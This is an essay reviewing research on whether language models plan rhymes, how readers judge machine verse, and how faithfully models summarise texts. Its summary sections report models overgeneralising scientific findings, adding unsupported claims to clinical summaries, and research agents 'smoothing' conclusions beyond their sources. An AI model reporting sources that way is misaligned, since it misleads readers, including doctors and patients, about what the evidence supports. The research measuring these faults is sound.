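Models may plan a phrase ahead more often than a whole line. Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B carry much of the steering effect that Maar and colleagues observed. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually influence word choice only near the end of the second line. Even in the carrot couplet, the word that Lindsey and colleagues traced, "like", comes just three words before "rabbit". But Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan further ahead, since injecting "green" sometimes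 changed the line from its first word.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the experiments on verse.

| Study | Models | Method | Effect on the rhyme | Did the words before it lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | Transcoder features | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases, over 25 poems | Yes, in the examples given |
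| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering vectors | Worked at the last word in all models, but clearly at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | More often than chance in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B–14B | Transcoder features | New rhyme in about 40% of lines by larger models | Not in general, with some short phrases as exceptions |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and patching | Patching the line break worked in 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B and almost never in other models | Not tested |
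| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Transcoder features, plus patching in one model | None from the line break | No sign of it |

Size explains part of the pattern. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, and Ma and Rui's probes did better in them. Jacopin describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because steering at the line break worked in the 9B Gemma2 while patching there failed in the 70B Llama.

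Whether a model plans ahead may also depend on its training. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models after post-training than in the same models before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model loses little by failing to prepare for a later word during prediction training, because it is always given the correct earlier words, as with Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped maps. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation hurts its results. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has trained otherwise identical models both ways and compared their couplets.

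Individual results depend heavily on the choice of tools. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished word and traced it back to the features that had contributed to it. Jacopin couldn't do this with the transcoders available to him, so he searched for features that promote a given word as output. Such features are most likely to act on the very next token, and he found that they did. In one of his models, injecting a different feature changed the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. He also notes that steering vectors differ in length by a factor of more than ten between models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs some models much more than others.

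But better tools would probably not have revealed a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, because Jacopin's patching test replaced everything the model had stored there. Limited tools more plausibly explain why Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in half of the poems.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. If planning only requires that a probe can read the coming rhyme, many of the larger models plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a decoder may have learned to reconstruct a property of the future text that the model itself never worked out. If the model must also use the information at the line break, only one of Ma and Rui's 14 models qualifies.

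Maar and colleagues agree with Hanna and Ameisen that the words before the rhyme have to help lead to it, but the two groups test this differently and disagree about the Qwen3 family. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test removes the first line, so it can detect even a slight tendency in the remaining words, and a model passes by beating chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the rhyme cue and the steering in place, and a strong push towards the new rhyme could easily hide a slight contribution from the words before it. The Qwen3 models most likely write towards the rhyme, but weakly and mostly in the last few words.

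A more decisive experiment would combine these studies' methods. Researchers could test a series of open models, including Gemma-3-27B, making changes only at the line break and using pairs of poems that differ in a single word. They would then check the rhyme, and also whether the new words lead up to it when the first line is removed. They would also swap candidates that share a sound, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "habit". If the model has stored only the "-abbit" sound, this swap should not affect the middle of the line. If it has chosen a word, "like" should appear with "rabbit" and disappear with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues have shown this for one couplet, but it would take hundreds to show how common it is. None of these studies tested a current leading model, so they can't show how such a model writes verse.

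### What a plan shows about "mere statistics"

"Only statistics" can mean several things, and evidence of planning affects each differently. One meaning is that models recall or stitch together old text. Planning doesn't settle whether they do, because a model reciting a sonnet might also represent the next rhyme in advance. The substitutions are stronger evidence against this claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a word that didn't belong in the poem and wrote a new, grammatical line that led up to it. It would be hard to do this by copying lines, though the new line could still contain familiar phrases such as "verdant green".

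The experiment rules out the simplest version of the claim that models track only which words go together. If the model used only a table of neighbouring words, a word it hadn't written yet couldn't affect its choice of "like". But association could still explain why "rabbit" became a candidate, since rabbits go with carrots and the word sounds like "grab it". The experiment doesn't show that the model represented a hungry man with a carrot. The plan produced a rhyme and a grammatical line leading to it, but the line compares the man's hunger to a rabbit, when comparing it to a starving rabbit's hunger would make more sense.

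The claim that everything a model does is calculation is consistent with any result, but it can't explain why Gemma-3-27B responds to changes at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Both models calculate, but they differ in what they calculate and when.

Evidence that a model plans a word does not show that it means anything by it, because planning to use a word is different from intending to tell someone something. Bender and colleagues could accept all the evidence that the model planned the word "rabbit" and still deny that it was talking about a rabbit. A complete lack of planning would not prove them right either, because a rapper who improvises every rhyme can mean each word.

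## What do readers' judgments of machine verse show?

Several research teams have asked readers to tell machine verse from human verse and to say how good the poems are. Porter and Machery (2024) report the best-known experiments of this kind in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*.

### ChatGPT and ten famous poets

Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five results for each poet, good or bad, and added five of the poet's own less familiar poems. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read the ten poems for one poet and guessed whether a person or AI had written each. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. They judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than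 the poets' own.

In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Some were told that a person had written the poems, some were told that AI had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the people who were told "AI" gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written the poems. The people who were told nothing preferred ChatGPT's poems.

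Porter and Machery think that readers liked ChatGPT's poems partly because they are easier to follow. When participants explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they wrote that it "doesn't make sense" more often for human poems than for ChatGPT's. Participants seem to have mistaken difficulty for incoherence, which they took as a sign that a machine wrote the poem.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of the 230 people in the second experiment who were told nothing about who wrote the poems. These readers rated each poem and then guessed its author. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call the poem human, whether a machine or a person had written it. So their guesses partly reflect how much they liked the poem. The order of the questions doesn't prove that the liking came before the guess,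 though, since a reader can suspect a machine while still reading.

### Davis's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all fifty imitations and reports in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that he found hardly a thought, metaphor or phrase in them that was at all original or interesting. In one imitation of Emily Dickinson, the speaker sees a bird hop along the grass, watches it "with a gentle talk", and then feels the world "amass". The first line is almost exactly Dickinson's own. "Amass" rhymes with "grass" but means nothing there. In an imitation of Allen Ginsberg, people chat in smoky cafés and are then lost in "deep combat". Lines like these fail as the couplet about the kettle would if it ended in "gown". One would expect them from a writer who reaches the end of the line with no rhyme prepared, but we can't tell from the poems alone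 whether this happened.

Davis also objects to the word "indistinguishable". Nearly all the imitations rhyme AABB or ABAB, even those of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme. Davis therefore proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas in one of those two patterns. This rule correctly classifies about 88% of the machine poems and 88% of the human ones. He devised it after seeing the poems, which gives it an advantage, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a general anthology. He expects that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind, but he didn't test this.

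At least one of the fifty machine poems, meant as an imitation of Chaucer, was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. ChatGPT also copied a whole stanza of Dickinson.

Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of the ratings and thinks it may be reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. He suspects Kipling or Frost would have done better with these readers than T. S. Eliot did. More than 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, though Porter and Machery found those with more experience did no better.

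Readers misjudged unsigned poems long before chatbots. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Some praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, and a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received.

### Later models and other languages

Porter and Machery's result has held up with newer models. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) tested 126 Czech speakers, many of them students. The researchers cut existing Czech poems at a natural break, gave the first part to GPT-4.5 and asked for one more stanza. Each reader then saw either the model's stanza or the poet's and judged who had written it. Readers were right 45.8% of the time overall (40.2% for contemporary poems and 51.4% for nonsense verse). Experience with poetry made no difference, though the sample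 included few professionals.

On a five-point scale, the readers liked the machine stanzas more (2.0 on average, against 1.4 for the poets'). But the stanzas they believed to be human averaged 2.3, and those they believed to be machine-made averaged 1.0. Ratings differed much more by supposed author than by real author. Marklová and colleagues can't tell whether readers rated a stanza lower because they suspected a machine or suspected a machine because they disliked the stanza.

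Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with Japanese haiku in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*. They asked 144 university students to judge whether each poem was written by a human or a machine. The students did no better than chance on poems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the much smaller StableLM-7B, but they recognised the work of three other small models 59% to 67% of the time. The researchers had already discarded every haiku that broke the 5-7-5 pattern or lacked a season word, so the students never saw the models' failures of form. Students were more likely to call a haiku human when they rated it highly for qualities such as fluency, but high ratings did not predict that they would be right.

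In both studies, the models got little help beyond a prompt. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) instead gave GPT-4 a seven-month poetry workshop in Hebrew. In each session they introduced a principle of poetry, asked for drafts, criticised them and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle for use in later sessions, but its weights never changed. The model chose the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher brought out a book of its poems.

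Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of the model's poems and three by well-known poets. They labelled the poets' work human 54% of the time and the model's 52% of the time. With only 150 judgments of each kind, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the model's favour to 18 in the poets', so the readers may have had some ability to tell the two apart that the test was too small to detect.

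The workshop failed to teach the model consistent rhyme and metre. Tohar and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction is the cause, because rhyme requires planning. This can't be the whole explanation, since some models represent a rhyme before they begin the line. Hebrew spelling may also have contributed, because it leaves out most vowels and so gives a text-only model even less information about sound than English spelling does.

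Park, Yu and Kim (2026), in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, found that better-prepared readers did notice a difference. Five native speakers who were studying Korean literature compared 40 sets of three poems: one by a person, one that GPT-5.2 wrote from a plain prompt, and one that it wrote with extra guidance. They ranked the three by how naturally each read as human poetry. First place earned two points and second place one, so the highest possible score from each reader was 80. The average scores were:

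| Poems | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with guidance | 45.0 |
| Human | 48.8 |

The five readers ranked the plain poems clearly below the human ones. The guided poems did not differ significantly from the human ones, but as Park and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The readers also agreed only modestly with one another.

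The guidance was to match the length of a reference poem, vary line lengths and line endings, use fewer connecting words and be less strict about spacing. It didn't cover imagery or meaning, yet it closed about four-fifths of the gap between the plain poems and the human ones. The readers' sense of what is human probably depended heavily on the shape of the poem, since instructions about spacing and line endings are unlikely to have made GPT-5.2 understand its subjects much better.

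### What experts notice

Reading poetry at school doesn't reliably help people identify machine-written poems. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reports that four people with more than ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems and did poorly. But a specialist in a form can check whether a poem follows its rules, whoever wrote it.

*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) compared specialists with models as judges. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose regulated verse has strict rules about tone and rhyme. The same models then graded the poems. Two professional scholars later graded 150 poems by the three models that the other models had marked highest.

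The model judges rated Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek about equally, but the scholars gave Qwen 4.53 out of 5 on average, against 3.76 for Gemma and 3.72 for DeepSeek. They gave Gemma only 1.72 for tone and rhyme, because it often broke the rules and sometimes put English words into Chinese lines. The model judges missed these faults. Their marks for the theme of Gemma's poems agreed fairly well with the scholars', but their marks for tone and rhyme showed no significant agreement. Only one scholar graded each poem, so it isn't known how far the two scholars would have agreed, though both would probably have counted an English word in a Tang poem as a fault.

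The scholars gave Qwen 4.46 for tone and rhyme, so Gemma's fault isn't common to all language models. But the comparison shows why a model's praise for another model's verse is poor evidence of quality. Ma and colleagues suspect that models with similar training data share blind spots.

In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025), a psychologist and published poet, compares his own way of writing with a model's. He describes how he wrote "The Sifter", an 18-line poem about memory in old age. It began with a line from a television drama in which a dying prince says that he must search the ashes of his mistakes for a few golden specks of happiness. Holyoak was 75, his house had recently burned down, and he had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of other houses. For about three months he made little progress beyond the first three lines. Two months in, he saw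 sea grass swaying under the water in Sweden. The sight kept coming back to him and reminded him of classical Chinese poetry, and he eventually decided to alternate formal rhymed stanzas with short, bare ones that each record a memory. He finished the poem three and a half months after starting.

Holyoak gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for 18 lines. He then showed both poems, without the authors' names, to an experienced poet and editor and to a young prize-winning poet. Both identified the machine's poem. The editor called it a closed system of platitudes, and the young poet called it unoriginal and bland. Unlike Porter and Machery's readers, they took complexity as a sign of a human author. Two people guessing at random would both be right a quarter of the time, so their reasons are more informative than their correct answers.

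GPT-5's poem also has a flaw that Holyoak doesn't mention. The speaker's mistakes drift away like ashes in the second stanza, but in the fourth he expects to find light in the ashes. The prince's image depends on the ashes still being there to search, and GPT-5's poem uses parts of that image without keeping them consistent.

Holyoak thinks the difference is in how the poems came about. He compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but a mark that no foot made isn't a footprint, even if it looks like one. If a poem is supposed to express somebody's experience, a poem by a system with no experience is a fake in the same sense. This argument assumes that models have no experience, and the two poems aren't evidence either way. The time each took isn't evidence either, since many good poems were written quickly and many bad ones took months.

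### Can readers tell, is the poem good, and did its maker understand it?

Readers' mistakes about who wrote a poem don't show that human and machine styles match. Davis's rule separated most of the poems that Porter and Machery's readers confused. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) nevertheless concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, after reporting that 16 readers judged the origin of poems correctly 44.69% of the time.

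When readers can't tell who wrote a poem, this says little about whether its maker understood it. Suppose a poem "passes" if a reader calls it human, and let $U$ stand for the claim that its maker understood it. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } U \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

A pass is evidence of understanding only to the extent that makers who understand their poems pass more often than makers who don't. The experiments give little reason to expect a large difference. The ten poets, including Plath and Dickinson, presumably understood their own poems, but they passed less often than ChatGPT did. Programs with no serious claim to understanding can also pass. Marklová and colleagues mention an early, poorly controlled test of a rule-based program called Racter, in which about 65%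 of readers couldn't identify the origin of the poems. Suppose, for illustration, that poems pass 60% of the time when the maker understands them and 50% of the time otherwise. One pass would then raise a 50% chance that the maker understands to only about 55%.

A poem's content can mislead in the same way. Tohar and colleagues cite a poem in which their digital poet wonders whether its voice is allowed to say "me", and they write that such self-reference narrows the difference between humans and machines. But speakers in human verse often doubt themselves, so a model trained on that verse could write such a poem even if it had no conception of itself.

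A bad poem doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Holyoak's older expert remarked that a person could easily have written GPT-5's poem, and most people who write platitudes about regret know what regret is. Writing well also takes several skills, and a writer can have some without the others. The scholars gave Gemma 1.72 for tone and rhyme but 4.56 for keeping to its theme. The Korean experiment also showed that a poem from a plain prompt may not be the best a model can do.

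Blandness may be a matter of taste or a habit from post-training. "Felt the world amass" is better evidence of a failure to understand, because "amass" fits the rhyme and nothing else. But this is only one line by one old model, and people looking for a rhyme have written lines just as bad.

### Reading and revising

A better test of understanding would give the model a poem it can't have seen and a task whose answer depends on how that poem works. Holyoak came close to this when he asked GPT-5 to interpret "The Sifter", which had never been on the internet. GPT-5 described the poem's two styles, its move from building to sifting, and its hopeful ending. Holyoak found nothing to dispute in the analysis. So the model that had written platitudes about the prince's words could give a sensible account of a much better poem on the same theme.

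But general praise and summary are easy to get right. Early in "The Sifter", the mind hopes to salvage "a gem or two" from the ashes. Holyoak explains that he took this literally and gave the poem exactly two short stanzas, which are the memories that the sifter finds. GPT-5's analysis doesn't make this connection. It treats the short stanzas as moments of immediacy that contrast with the longer, retrospective ones. A specific question, such as why there are two short stanzas, would have been a harder test. Researchers would also have to ask human readers, who might miss the connection too.

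Continuing a poem is also partly a test of reading. One of the Czech originals, a poem in free verse, describes two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum. According to Marklová and colleagues, the dead jellyfish may allude to a war memorial outside and underline the poem's anti-war meaning. GPT-4.5 continued the poem with rhymes and a romantic cliché about time stopping when two people look into each other's eyes. A reader who saw only that stanza could easily have thought a person wrote it. As a response to the poem, however, the stanza suggests that the model either did not detect the anti-war meaning or detected it but still defaulted to conventional verse. To find out which, researchers could write two versions of such a poem, one with the memorial and one without, and compare many continuations of each. If the continuations never differed, the model would not be using the clue.

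In the Hebrew workshop, the model rewrote its poems in response to criticism, but the fifty readers judged only finished poems. It would have been more informative to test the revisions by showing judges each criticism with the drafts before and after it, and asking whether the new draft fixed that fault without spoiling the rest.

In a simple test of this kind, a researcher could give a model the couplet about the kettle and ask it to keep the first line but have the rain wake everyone. The model would have to remove "No one stirred" and still end on a rhyme for "down". The researcher could then ask for a version in which the first line ends with "the rain had passed", so that "town" no longer rhymes and there is no rain left to wake anyone. A model that attended only to sound would leave people asleep in the first revision or have them wake to rain that had already stopped in the second.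 Judges could check each change without deciding whether the couplet was good or guessing who had written it.

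## How faithful are the summaries, and what do the errors show?

A summary is easier to judge than a poem, because anyone can check it against its source. A good summary picks out what matters, reports correctly who did what to whom, preserves the limits on any claim, and adds nothing. The last three are matters of faithfulness, the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports.

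Take this invented news item:

*Nurses at a hospital in Leeds taught forty junior doctors a new way to insert drips. In patients over 70, these doctors then needed fewer attempts than their colleagues. In younger patients the training made no difference.*

The table lists three possible summaries and shows how many words and pairs of neighbouring words each shares with the faithful one.

| Version | Summary | Words in common | Pairs in common |
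|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Nurses taught doctors a way to insert drips that took fewer attempts with older patients. | 15 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Roles reversed | Doctors taught nurses a way to insert drips that took fewer attempts with older patients. | 15 of 15 | 11 of 14 |
| Limit dropped | Nurses taught doctors a way to insert drips that took fewer attempts with patients. | 14 of 15 | 12 of 14 |

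Word-overlap scores like ROUGE barely separate the summaries in the table. "Junior medics pricked the elderly less often after lessons from ward staff" is also faithful but shares no words with the table's faithful version. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires a person to read the source and the summary, or a program to check the summary claim by claim.

### Stories the models had not seen

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked nine experienced writers for 25 short stories that had never appeared online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70B summarised each story, and the story's writer judged the summaries. These models date from 2023, so the scores don't describe current models.

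To check that the stories were new to the models, the researchers measured how well a smaller Llama predicted them. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in the model's training data, and between 9.2 and 21.6 for the new stories.

The stories' authors gave full marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models made mistakes in more than half of their summaries. That figure is rough because the second-highest mark meant that a summary was mostly accurate but unclear in places, which isn't always an error. On the other hand, when the authors marked individual errors, they found almost one per summary even among those with full marks. Llama was also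 at a disadvantage because it couldn't take in a long story at once. It summarised the pieces and then summarised those summaries, and it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

Most of the faithfulness errors (62 of 104) concerned what characters did or felt, and many came from missing something the story only implied. In one story, a narrator on a mountain summit says "The cold settled into me", meaning that he dies there, but in the summary he decides to stay. In another, Claude didn't take a narrator's warm cheeks as a sign of attraction. A third narrator, who is unreliable, says he wants a small, normal life and has met a girl who is just like him and loves travelling. GPT-4 reported that they share a desire for a simple life. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, though there were only ten such stories and the differences were small.

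The writers also highly praised some of the summaries. One wrote that a summary contained analysis they hadn't done as the story's writer. GPT-4 and Claude did as well on the longer stories, up to 10,000 tokens, as on the short ones.

Nobody asked human readers to summarise the same stories. Some would surely miss the death on the summit too, and without knowing how many, we can't say how much worse the models did than a careful reader.

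In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 16 novels, most of which came out after January 2025. GPT-4o first went through each book in short sections and listed each section's theme, supporting points and details. Each model then received a whole book and wrote short summaries in answer to questions about particular sections. The models lost details more often than themes, and they did worse on questions about meaning than on questions about events. Their performance also varied with where the material appeared in the book.

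That is some evidence about new books, but little about subtext. Deng and colleagues discarded any listed point that involved speculation, which probably removed most of what a story only implies. They also relied on GPT-4o for the scoring, although it agreed with experts more than 90% of the time.

### People and models on the same texts

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested much more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The material was Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. Readers ranked one human summary and five machine summaries of each text without knowing who or what had written them. They ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time.

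On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the machine summaries on faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues think this explains why some earlier studies found that people preferred machine summaries. Readers who give only an overall rating may be rewarding smooth prose.

The human summaries came from public collections, so the models might have trained on them. To rule out any effect of this, the team had people write 120 new summaries without AI, taking up to two hours on each. With these, the human lead in faithfulness grew slightly on all five kinds of material.

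People add things too. In another test, software split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the source alone, with a score of 1 meaning that the source supported every claim. On four of the five collections, the human summaries scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and the models scored between 0.72 and 0.80. On the fifth, which consisted of scientific papers, people scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. The human texts in that collection were news articles for the general public, and their writers had added background that wasn't in the papers. When the software could also look for support on the web, people again scored higher than the models.

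Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, because it counts true background as invention. That is a good point about accuracy, but background from elsewhere is still an addition, so in the strict sense the models were more faithful than people on the scientific papers. Whether such additions help depends on what the reader wanted, and someone who asks what a paper says may not want them.

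The models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did, and condensed the text less.

### Claims broader than the evidence

The drip summary without the word "older" has the fault that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, set out to measure. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as general if it did any of the following:

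- described a whole category without saying how many ("children like sweets")
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was general and the original's was not.

One of the trials found that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses and the 26 weeks, and the trial's conclusion, as Peters and Chin-Yee quote it, doesn't mention safety.

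DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models overgeneralised least, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote general conclusions for 40 of 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 originally had one, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

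These percentages aren't rates of falsehood, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. In one of their printed examples, the original finding is that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary says that it "does not" increase them significantly. Most readers would accept that as a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee reply that researchers may have chosen the narrower wording because their evidence didn't justify more, and that someone who asks for a summary should get the claim the researchers made.

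The human baseline was NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but the models' summaries of the same 100 articles were, with an odds ratio of 4.85 compared with the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a general conclusion, to take an invented figure, that ratio would put the models at 55%, which is less than three times as often. Medical experts are also a high standard. University press offices have reasons to exaggerate and might do no better than the models. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Claude.

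All of these models are now old, but current systems that search the web and write long reports have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call it "smoothing" when a conclusion goes beyond what the cited documents support as a whole, even if some of them do support it. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another collected evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as material smoothing. About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions reached that level, as did about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

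I trust the ranking more than the percentages, because an agent told to find objections will usually find some. Writing such a report is also harder than summarising one text, since the system has to weigh conflicting sources.

### Clinical trials

In medicine, an unfaithful summary can affect a patient's treatment. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the records of 200 clinical trials. Each model wrote one version of each summary for doctors, one for patients and one for the organisations that pay for treatment, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to state when information was missing.

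One person then graded 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average grade of 1.55. Accuracy with numbers averaged 2.29, and the handling of statistics 2.73. So the models were better at copying results correctly than at avoiding unsupported additions. With one grader and 51 items, these figures are tentative. We also don't know how many of the unsupported claims were false. Some may have been ordinary medical background, like the additions in the human science news.

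Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries automatically, using a small model to estimate how likely each sentence was to follow from the trial record. Those scores had practically no correlation with the human grades for unsupported claims ($r = -0.06$). Williams suggests that the scoring model can miss plausible additions, such as an explanation of how a drug works, because they don't contradict the record. Giving the summarising models related research papers improved the automatic score by about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain was statistically significant but tiny, and the score doesn't reliably detect unsupported claims, which are the main problem.

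Williams cites a much larger study of clinical text by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences, found invented content in 1.47% of them, and rated 44% of those cases as major. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because one counts sentences and the other grades whole summaries. If each sentence in a ten-sentence summary had an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 14% of summaries would contain at least one. Differences in the tasks and in what the graders counted could explain most of the remaining gap.

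### What happens inside the model

Researchers know much less about how models summarise than about how they rhyme. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) compares the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, before and after extra training on news summaries. After this training, 62% of its attention heads concentrated their attention on fewer tokens. One head began attending to the first sentences of paragraphs, which makes sense for news. Mishra locates a "summarization circuit" mainly in layers 2, 3 and 5.

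The main evidence for this circuit is that training only those three layers, with a method that takes little compute and leaves the original weights unchanged, worked better than the method's standard version. But the paper gives no results for training three other layers, so the improvement may not come from the choice of layers. It also reports that attention changed most in layers 5 to 8, which only partly overlap with the circuit. The fully trained model was also a poor summariser. Its three ROUGE scores average about 13, well below the score the GPT-2 paper reports for three sentences picked at random from the article, although scores from different teams aren't strictly comparable.

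Even if the location is right, we still don't know how the model selects facts for the summary. Mishra acknowledges that the study didn't trace causes, but an experiment like the ones on couplets could. Researchers could take two versions of an article that differ only in whether a treatment worked for everyone or only for older patients, copy the model's internal activity at the words that differ from one run to the other, and see whether the summary changes.

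### Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

Misreporting a text doesn't prove that a system failed to understand it, since people often misreport what they read too. Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists overgeneralised from their own results, and Liu and colleagues' software found unsupported claims in human summaries of every kind. The models' summaries were usually worse than the human ones, but an error is evidence of misunderstanding only if other explanations are less likely.

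Some errors are better evidence of misunderstanding than others. An editor who understood the item about the nurses might cut the word "older" to save space, but would not have the doctors teach the nurses. The summary in which the dying narrator decides to stay on the mountain is like the one that reversed those roles, because it also gets the story wrong. But it shows a failure on only one point in one story, and the same group of models produced readings that impressed the authors.

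Overgeneralising is the best-documented error, and it has at least three possible causes other than a general inability to understand: careless reading, a bias towards familiar phrases, and training to please people.

Carelessness should cause more errors in longer texts, and other kinds of error show some sign of this. When models acted as judges in Liu and colleagues' study, the human lead in faithfulness on scientific papers was 0.26 points for the shortest third and 0.57 for the longest. But Peters and Chin-Yee found overgeneralisation even in summaries of abstracts, which are only about a paragraph long. Skipping pages doesn't explain the differences between research systems either. Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems and found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol smoothed the least, although Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They do report that reading the full documents can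 reduce smoothing.

Careless errors should also go in both directions. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had general ones, so a model that was careless about this difference should change a similar share of each. The table gives these shares, calculated from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts for summaries from a simple prompt.

| Model | Narrow conclusions made general (of 80) | General conclusions made narrow (of 20) |
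|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changes look random, but Llama's and ChatGPT-4o's clearly show a systematic shift towards broader claims, even allowing for the small number of general conclusions.

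One possible explanation is that models favour probable text, as GPT-4 did with simple ciphers. Scientists often write "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" without saying in whom, so a model might use the same phrasing. Some of the errors with the short stories also fit this explanation. One author complained of a "hypernormative" reading, and in another case Claude wrongly assumed a conventional heterosexual couple.

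But one of Peters and Chin-Yee's results is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this idea. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token. At zero, where the program always picks the most probable token, the odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If the general wording were the most probable continuation, a temperature of zero should have produced more of it. The result rests on only 400 summaries, all from older models.

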